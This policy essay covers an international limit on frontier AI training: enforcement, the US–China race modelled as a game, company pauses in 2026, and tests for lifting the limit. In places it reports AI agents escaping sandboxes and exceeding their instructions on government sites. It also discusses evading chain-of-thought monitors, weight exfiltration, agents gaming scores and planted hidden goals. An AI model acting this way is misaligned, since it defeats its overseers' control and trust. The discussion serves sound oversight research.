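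Without such an authority, the chief executives of a few companies would continue to decide which AI systems the world has to live with, and voters cannot replace them. Giving this power to government officials would be more dangerous in one respect, because a government can combine control over AI with police and military force. An international agency would be harder for voters to remove than a government, although it would probably depend on its member states to carry out its orders.

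### Enforcement by force

The last resort in MIRI's drafts is bombing a data centre, which could start a war because it is an attack on the country where the data centre stands, whatever the attacker's reasons. The 15-seat version cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and most governments would not regard training a model as one. Members would agree in advance not to treat proper protective actions as aggression, but a treaty cannot impose that promise on countries that never signed it.

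Earlier attempts to stop weapons programmes by force are not encouraging. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council condemned the attack, and Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, but later searches found no stockpiles. Evidence about AI training could be just as misleading, since a power meter might pick up other machinery, or a hidden site might turn out to be a cryptocurrency mine. Such evidence is enough to justify an inspection but not an air strike.

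MIRI's position is consistent if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because even a serious war would then be the smaller danger. A government that put the risk at 1 per cent would reach a different conclusion, especially if the country suspected of breaking the treaty had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres would also not be very believable, since carrying it out could lead to the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

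The threat of attack is more realistic against a smaller country, but the other penalties are also more likely to work there. A country that cannot make its own AI chips depends on imports, and members could stop those imports long before it had enough chips for a dangerous training run. A treaty that relied on inspections, export controls and sanctions would therefore keep most of its power over smaller states without authorising any country to attack another on its own judgement. It would be weakest against the United States and China, which would comply mainly if each still thought the agreement was in its interest.

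## Would a limit hand the lead to a rival company or country?

Opponents of a training limit fear that careful developers would obey it while a rival cheated or never signed up, leaving the rival with the most capable AI systems. The size of this risk depends on how far ahead the leaders are, what each side could gain by racing, and how much each can find out about the other.

### The objection at its strongest

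A company that stops training while its rivals continue may lose customers and staff to them, which leaves it with less money for chips. If it was more careful than its rivals, stopping also puts a less careful company in the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. Shareholders add to the pressure, since about 40 per cent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

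A binding limit solves much of this problem within one country because it stops every company there at the same time, as long as foreign rivals can't take their place.

The objection is harder to answer for states. No court can force the United States or China to comply. If more capable AI brings a decisive military or economic advantage, a government whose rival cheated might never catch up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian regimes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

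MIRI, which supports a halt, accepts part of this concern. It writes that if only some countries stopped, the most responsible developers would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. It expects a halt by the leading country alone to fail, because the second-place country would catch up and then carry on as before.

### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds about two months, because Epoch AI compares release dates and American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, and quotes an estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. Trump claimed a lead of at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set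 up AI safety channel*.

If the United States stopped completely and China carried on at its present pace, Chinese developers would catch up in roughly six to nine months on most of these estimates. After that they would probably slow down, because part of their pace comes from following American companies. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), buy training data months later at a much lower price, and copy techniques that others have shown to work.

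The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, lets the Chinese companies make up about half of that lead.

The same estimate gives a rough idea of how much a slowdown would shrink the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it equals a 13-month lead, each doubling equals a little over three months. American companies could stop using half their computing power for development and still have almost four months of their seven-month lead. If they gave up three quarters, the lead would almost disappear. This calculation ignores that slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy.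 For that reason, ChinaTalk thinks the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead.

The United States' hardware lead over China will probably last for several years. In early 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The gap is wider between single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts one of China's largest AI data centres at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

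Huawei, China's leading chip designer, also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's chips do more computation for each gigabyte of memory, and that advantage grows from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a gap in the total computing power of the chips produced of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

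The American lead is therefore long enough for a slowdown of some months, but a halt of several years would need China's agreement.

### Two versions of the race

A simple game shows what such an agreement would have to achieve. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their training or race. The numbers say how good each outcome is for them:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
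| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Verification can deter racing. Suppose that inspectors catch a racer with probability p, and that the racer then faces a penalty F. This lowers the average payoff from racing by pF, to 4 − pF against a restrained rival. Restraint is then at least as good as racing when pF is 1 or more, whether or not the rival races. With a penalty of 2, inspectors have to catch at least half of all violations, but with a penalty of 10, catching one in ten is enough.

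Between great powers, the main penalty for cheating may be that the other side starts racing too. If inspectors catch the cheater early enough, it gets 1 instead of 4, a penalty of 3, and they need to catch at least a third of violations to deter cheating. If they discover the cheating only after the cheater has won, this penalty has no effect. So how early inspectors would find hidden training matters as much as whether they would find it.

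The second version changes one number. Racing against a restrained rival now pays 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would own a system whose values it could not verify. If B restrains, A does best by restraining too, since 3 is more than 2. But if B races, A still prefers to race. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will comply with probability q:

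restraint pays 3q, and racing pays 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

If each side thinks the chance that the other will comply (q) is at least 50 per cent, restraint is at least as good as breaking the limit, even without a penalty. Verification is useful in this case because it can reassure each side that the other is complying.

Even fairly weak inspections can reassure A that B is complying. Suppose A puts the chance that B is complying at 40 per cent, which is low enough that A would race. Inspectors who would expose a cheater half the time then examine B's data centres and find nothing. A's estimate should rise to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 per cent, and A now does better by holding back.

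A company is harder to reassure when it has more rivals. If it has four, and any one of them could spoil the agreement by racing, it must think each about 84 per cent likely to comply to believe there is a 50 per cent chance that all four will (0.84⁴ is about 0.5). A national law would help partly because one inspectorate could check all five companies.

### Which game people think they are playing

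Amodei's warning about authoritarian projects pulling ahead fits the first game, at least between countries. He thinks careful developers can build AI safely, so winning the race could be worth a great deal. MIRI's view is closer to the second game, or a more extreme version of it, because it expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, which would leave nothing to win. But MIRI concedes that a state which believes it can win before others stop it might "dash for the finish line", and that others might then abandon the agreement. Governments act on what they believe the payoffs are, so MIRI's game describes their choices only if they share its view of the danger.

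In both games, unverified values affect how attractive winning the race looks. Winning would look more attractive if a developer could show that its system was aligned, and much less attractive if everyone accepted that nobody could control the winning system. Better evidence of danger could therefore partly substitute for a penalty.

The United States and China may be pursuing different goals in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, argued that China's leaders did not really believe in superintelligence and planned to follow one or two years behind while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster. A government with that plan loses less from a cap on training than one that hopes to win through a single very capable model. It might also see little reason to accept intrusive inspections.

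The leader may also prefer racing to a mutual halt. Suppose the United States expected to win and valued a race at 3.5 instead of 1, but still valued mutual restraint at 3. Even perfect inspections would not persuade it to sign an agreement, because it would still prefer to race. It would want an agreement only if it came to expect less from the race. The White House's public statements in 2026 fit this version best.

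### What companies did in 2026

The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier", released in late July 2026, asked for the means to slow AI research in case a slowdown ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not exist yet. Senior signers included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, according to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

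The signatories disagreed on what to do next, as comments quoted in The Decoder show. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

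The statement is good evidence that many insiders would rather have the option of mutual restraint than be forced to race. It is weaker evidence of what their companies would do, because signing required little of them and didn't commit anyone to stopping.

OpenAI gave up more by pausing. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September the company stopped training its most capable models again. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company was also reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected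 to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI used the time to send teams of AI agents against its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their closed environments and reach the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI repaired these flaws and restarted training on 1 October. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review but had not verified OpenAI's repairs to them.

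It is hard for outsiders to tell even how long this pause lasted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it paused reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models for 11 days, which means the pause began about 20 September. An Associated Press report carried by KQED says OpenAI decided to pause on or shortly after 25 September. OpenAI may have stopped different kinds of work on different days, but a rival that had agreed to match the pause would have needed to know those dates.

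Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, though no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other projects. That is a real sacrifice, since these people are scarce. But the delay covers only the pretraining of one future model. Qian cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that by late 2026 pretraining would take only about 7 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power, and post-training 55 per cent. The delay could still hold back the next generation, because post-training needs a pretrained model to start from.

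Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. Tech Trenches notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. The blog also mentions an earlier decision that probably set Anthropic back more. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said this had probably lost it a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the training delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

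OpenAI's rivals did not pause with it. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. These releases do not prove that Google sped up because others had paused, since it must have begun work on the models earlier.

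Sacks disagreed with the companies' calls for coordination. If they think their unreleased models are frightening, he wrote in September, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack (reported in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

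Sacks is right that a company can stop on its own, and OpenAI showed that it can do so quickly. But these pauses lasted days or weeks, and companies used them mainly to improve security and alignment for models they still meant to train. None tested whether a company would stay stopped for a year while a rival overtook it, as a long limit would require.

The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI have also called on all frontier companies to agree on a framework for pacing. They said that coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their proposal suits the second game, where each company restrains itself because it expects the others to. It would still need outsiders to check compliance, and legal protection from competition law.

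### What the two governments said and wrote down

President Trump has rejected a slowdown several times. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he accepted a need for some guardrails but gave no details. The next day he called the industry's warnings "a hoax".

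Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that month. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this position with Xi's call to keep the development of AI under human control. Xi did not propose a limit on training either. After the summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News also quotes him as saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". That view is a problem for any verified limit, since inspections require each side to open up to the other.

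Both governments put two modest steps in writing: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announces them. *Urgent* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same steps.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safety guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific commitment in a television interview the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should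 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's wording, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was more general and referred to preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written, in the September fact sheet | Written, in September |
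| Channel for AI incidents | Written, in the September fact sheet | Written, in September |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent in November | Only a general reference to human control |
| Minimum guardrails | Spoken, by Trump in November, without details | Only a general reference to preventing risks |
| A limit on training | None | None |

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military commitment would work. An unwritten commitment is also hard to verify, because inspectors need to know exactly what each side has promised.

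The incident channel may be more useful than it looks. If a model escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese servers, a quick explanation through it might stop China from treating the attack as deliberate. The two governments would also get practice judging whether the other's technical claims are true. But the channel relies on each side to report its own incidents, and it does not restrain training.

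### What arms control can teach

Critics often point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Free Beacon argues that American protection did more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It notes that Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and that most South Koreans now want their own weapons. It also argues that the United States cannot offer the kind of guarantee that would make a similar AI treaty work.

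The critics' best-known example is weaker than it seems. Of the four countries that Free Beacon counts as new nuclear powers, only North Korea broke the NPT; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. MIRI points out that North Korea then faced crippling sanctions, and that other countries repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. But sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret nuclear work because they mostly visited sites Iraq had declared, and the full extent of that work came out only after the 1991 Gulf War.

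The NPT is also a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China. It let five countries keep their weapons and asked the rest not to acquire any, whereas a limit on training would have to restrain the two leading countries. Treaties between the superpowers are a closer comparison. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The inspections reassured both sides for years, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. It had detected the violation but could not make Russia comply.

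The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The treaty did not deter the Soviets from cheating because they had little chance of being caught, and it did not reassure them because they had no reason to think the Americans would be caught if they cheated.

A limit on AI chips would be harder to maintain than a limit on warheads in some ways and easier in others. A single hidden warhead can destroy a city, but a violator would need thousands of hidden chips running for months to train a frontier model with today's methods, so inspectors can miss more chips than warheads without the limit failing. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, while uranium is found in many countries. MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country outside an agreement would gradually lose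 much of its useful stock.

But unlike warheads, chips earn money every day, so companies will resist giving up training far more than arms manufacturers resisted giving up one type of missile. Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing, not just count them. The computation needed for a given AI capability falls considerably from year to year, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb does not.

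The biggest difference between AI limits and the missile treaties may be how much a country could gain by cheating. During the Cold War, a few extra missiles would not have let either superpower escape retaliation, so neither had much to gain from a small violation. If a few months' lead in AI allowed a country to disarm its rival, cheating would be far more tempting. The missile treaties are therefore encouraging mainly if an AI lead is less decisive than many people in the race believe.

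### Whether export controls help an agreement

American export controls stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips, and supporters think the controls make a slowdown safer. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in computing power partly to such controls. Amodei wants to keep that lead as large as possible so that American companies have room to slow down. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A Chinese developer with that much hardware could catch up much faster during an American slowdown.

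This strategy is weak because nobody has said when the lead would be large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. If every increase in the lead becomes a reason to seek a larger one, the slowdown will never start. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also challenges Anthropic's assumption that the contest will be decided within about two years, an assumption that makes every month of the lead seem so important.

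Chip controls can also make China less willing to sign an agreement. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterwards that they would continue. To Beijing, a proposal to freeze AI while the United States owns most of the chips could easily look like a way to make the American lead permanent. The controls also encourage smuggling and a separate Chinese supply chain, both of which make chips harder for inspectors to count.

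The United States could use the controls as a bargaining tool instead. It could offer China more computing power in return for inspections and a limit on training, and withdraw the offer if China cheated. In the game, this raises the payoff for mutual restraint and adds a penalty for racing. But chips already in China would be hard to take back. MIRI suggests offering countries access to the coalition's own computing clusters for approved uses. That would be a safer first step, because the United States could cut off access to a data centre on its own territory within minutes.

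## What would have to be shown before the limit was lifted?

If governments limit training because nobody can verify what AI systems value, they should lift the limit once someone can verify it, or once developers can show without that knowledge that a system is safe. If the law doesn't define what evidence would be enough, the limit either becomes a permanent ban or ends when governments lose patience, whether or not the next system is safe. Defining the evidence also gives companies a reason to pay for the research needed to produce it.

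Some supporters want a permanent limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes closing the "gates" to superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. Most proposals are for a temporary limit but include little detail on how it would end. The voluntary pauses of 2026 had no outside condition for ending, since OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its own standards.

### How earlier treaties end

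*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks for precedents among treaties on weapons and the environment. None of these treaties names an achievement that would end the whole treaty. They run for a fixed term or indefinitely, and most let a country leave if it gives notice.

The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a 15-year term and could be extended five years at a time. A country could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is closer to a cap on training in one way, because it limited the size of warships not yet built. Any member could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason. Japan did so in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The 1972 treaty on missile defences had no end date, but the United States left in 2002.

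In these cases countries left because their interests had changed, not because the danger had passed. Negotiators had little reason to plan for the danger to end, since no amount of research makes a nuclear warhead safe to own. A limit on AI training is different, because many of its supporters think researchers could eventually solve the problem behind it.

Even if the agreement had no exit clause, countries could end it under the general law of treaties if all of them consented, or in rare cases after a fundamental change that nobody had foreseen. Finke thinks a likely example would be a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have.

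The most useful precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. It mainly committed countries to research, and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later, when countries knew more about what to restrict. Finke would instead apply the limits on AI training from the start and work out the conditions for relaxing them over the following years.

### Finke's criteria and recommendation

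Finke judges exit conditions by four properties, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy:** the condition tracks whether the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents try to keep the limit in place.
2. **Sovereignty:** a state has a way out if its view of the risks changes.
3. **Verifiability:** all members can tell whether somebody has met the condition.
4. **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

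No option does well on all four:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
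| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

"Preparedness" includes safety research and society's ability to cope with more capable AI. It is the only option graded high for accuracy, but Finke calls measuring it an open problem. The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. A few years without incidents from today's models would be weak evidence about much more capable ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

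Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them before the five years ended, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so the members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

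This plan is vulnerable to disagreement among members. A member that wants to resume training could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, and the limit would end even though nobody had shown anything. If the limit instead continued until every member agreed to lift it, a member that benefited from it could keep it in place indefinitely. Finke mentions a possible compromise, in which only some of the members would have to approve a move to the next phase. The limit could then continue by default without giving any one country a veto over relaxing it.

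### A date, a vote, a test or a safety case

A fixed date for lifting the limit would be easy to check but unrelated to the danger. Companies could prepare for it, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. A date is more useful as a deadline for reviewing the limit than as a reason to lift it.

A council of experts could weigh evidence that no fixed rule anticipated. Finke considers asking it, for example, how likely a catastrophe would be over the next 25 years with and without the limit. But governments might care more about unemployment than the council does, or accept more risk, and then resent having to follow its answer. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Mathematicians agree on what those problems are, but nobody has written a comparable list for alignment.

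NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress first, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. On that view, even a system that passed every safety test would need political approval.

A technical test leaves less room for argument, but a safeguard that passes may fail later. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers tried to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten questions. After 3,000 hours, none had found a way to get all ten answers, although many had got some. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had got all ten. If governments had lifted a limit after the first round, they would have relied on a safeguard that was about to fail.

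A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so that critics can challenge any step. thezvi quotes four claims about subversion that Apollo Research is checking at OpenAI, which could form part of a safety case.

Critics also have to examine how the claims fit together. Suppose a safety case has four claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the system is safe only when all four are true, there is about an 81 per cent chance that they all are. If any one true claim is enough to make it safe, the chance that all four are false is about 6 in a million. Both figures assume that the claims are independent, but a model that was good at hiding its intentions could make several false claims look true at once.

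*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI already requires an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. Under a binding limit, someone outside the company would have to approve the case. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's plan to stop models with inadequate safeguards would leave the capability thresholds to a qualified agency.

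A safety case reviewed by an independent council is probably the best of these options, because it can take account of new evidence but must still include an argument for why the system is safe. The treaty could require certain tests as a minimum and set dates for review. But the council would still need to know how much evidence of safety a pass on each test provided.

### Monitorability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. One suitable milestone, Pachocki writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

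The proposal is not yet an exit condition. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty. Pachocki himself had argued in September that OpenAI could not do this alone and that commitments to "formal safety bars" needed outside enforcement, according to a summary of his essay in *An Alien Mind*.

To test monitorability, outsiders could train copies of a model to pursue a hidden task alongside their ordinary work, then count how often the developer's monitor caught the hidden task and how often it raised a false alarm. A pass would show that the developer can catch this kind of behaviour in this model. The model might still have bad values, but these are less dangerous if people can see their effects and intervene in time. OpenAI's Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, can cut off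 a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

How much protection a monitor gives depends on how many harmful actions the model needs to complete undetected. Suppose the monitor catches 99 per cent of them. If the model needs three, it has a one-in-a-million chance of completing them all undetected, provided the monitor's errors are independent. If it needs only one, such as copying its weights to an outside server, it has a 1 per cent chance on the first attempt, and it could improve that chance by waiting until the monitor was weakest.

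A system with bad values could therefore pass by behaving well throughout the test, or by planning openly in easy cases and not writing out its reasoning when more was at stake. Each new model would also need its own test. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted by thezvi. Pachocki expects the main auditing methods to get even worse as models become more capable.

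This condition could also hold back a safer model. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. The delay would still be reasonable, because developers need good monitoring to confirm that such a model is safer.

### Planted values in blind trials

Blind trials would test whether auditors can find bad values. One team would train a hidden bad goal into some models and leave others unchanged. A second team would examine all of them without knowing which had the goal. These trials would extend the audit Anthropic published in 2025, in which three of four teams found a planted objective.

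Passing the test would give an error rate, which most evidence about values lacks. If the auditors found the planted goal in all 50 flawed models, the 95 per cent upper bound on their miss rate would be about 6 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, they would need to find it in all of about 300. They would also have to examine enough unaltered models to show that they rarely raised false alarms.

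Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has bad values. If auditors miss 6 per cent of such models and never flag a good one, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 1.5 per cent. This would be very useful evidence, but only if the auditors find natural flaws as reliably as planted ones. If they miss half the natural flaws, a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 11 per cent.

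Natural flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a goal with brief extra training, which may leave obvious traces, while a natural disposition can develop gradually over months. The planting team can also include only flaws that somebody has thought of. A system with a new kind of bad goal, or one that recognised the audit, could still pass. The trials would be more convincing if several independent teams planted the flaws and kept their methods secret from the auditors.

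The test also has a safety problem, because researchers trying it at the next level of capability would have to deliberately build a very capable model with bad values. They could plant a harmless goal instead, such as a secret preference for one company's products, but auditors who can find such a goal might still miss a plan to escape.

### Predicting behaviour from the internals

The most demanding test would require researchers to understand a model's internals well enough to predict what it will do. They would study the network, write down predictions for situations nobody had tried, and then run the model. Their predictions would have to be better than those of a team that had seen only the model's earlier behaviour, to show that studying the internals had helped.

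Finke describes a version based on features, the distinct concepts that a network represents. Researchers would have to list every feature involved in a capable model's outputs and explain when each one arises. If they could do this, they could look for what would make the model behave differently, so they would no longer have to rely on it behaving naturally during a test.

A partial explanation could let a bad system pass. Suppose researchers predict 99.99 per cent of a model's outputs correctly, but some of the outputs they miss come from a rule that makes the model sabotage its successor when it gets the chance. Ordinary tests might never trigger that rule. The predictions would have to cover rare, high-stakes situations, and researchers would have to show that the unexplained parts of the network could not take control of the model's behaviour.

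A mathematical proof could in principle close this gap. Under a plan that Finke cites, researchers would extract the algorithms a network has learned and prove that these meet a safety requirement. But the proof would cover only the requirement as written, and nobody knows how to define harm completely in mathematics. Many developers regard provably safe AI as out of reach, so a limit that could be lifted only after such a proof might in practice be permanent.

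### Whether the time would produce an answer

AI systems can already do some alignment research quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. They could not see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

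The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had not been trying to improve on, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 experienced researchers suggested methods for seven of the problems, the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts.

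An early experiment on a production model is more relevant to future systems. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If weaker models can help align stronger ones, researchers could get a lot done while a limit is in place.

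But these were all problems that could already be measured. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures have no benchmark for the agents to improve on. They also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. The monitors caught these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

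AI models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with experienced researchers'. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

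The human figure is also an estimate, made by taking a different researcher's score for each proposal and checking which proposal scored higher. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. Neither the people nor the models had long to assess the proposals. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each one.

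The human results suggest that an expert council might also struggle to agree. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before they discussed their disagreements. It rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only judgements in which they felt strongly confident. The 77 per cent figure also leaves out close calls, because the benchmark includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. A council deciding whether researchers had solved alignment would need much more time and evidence, and might still be divided.

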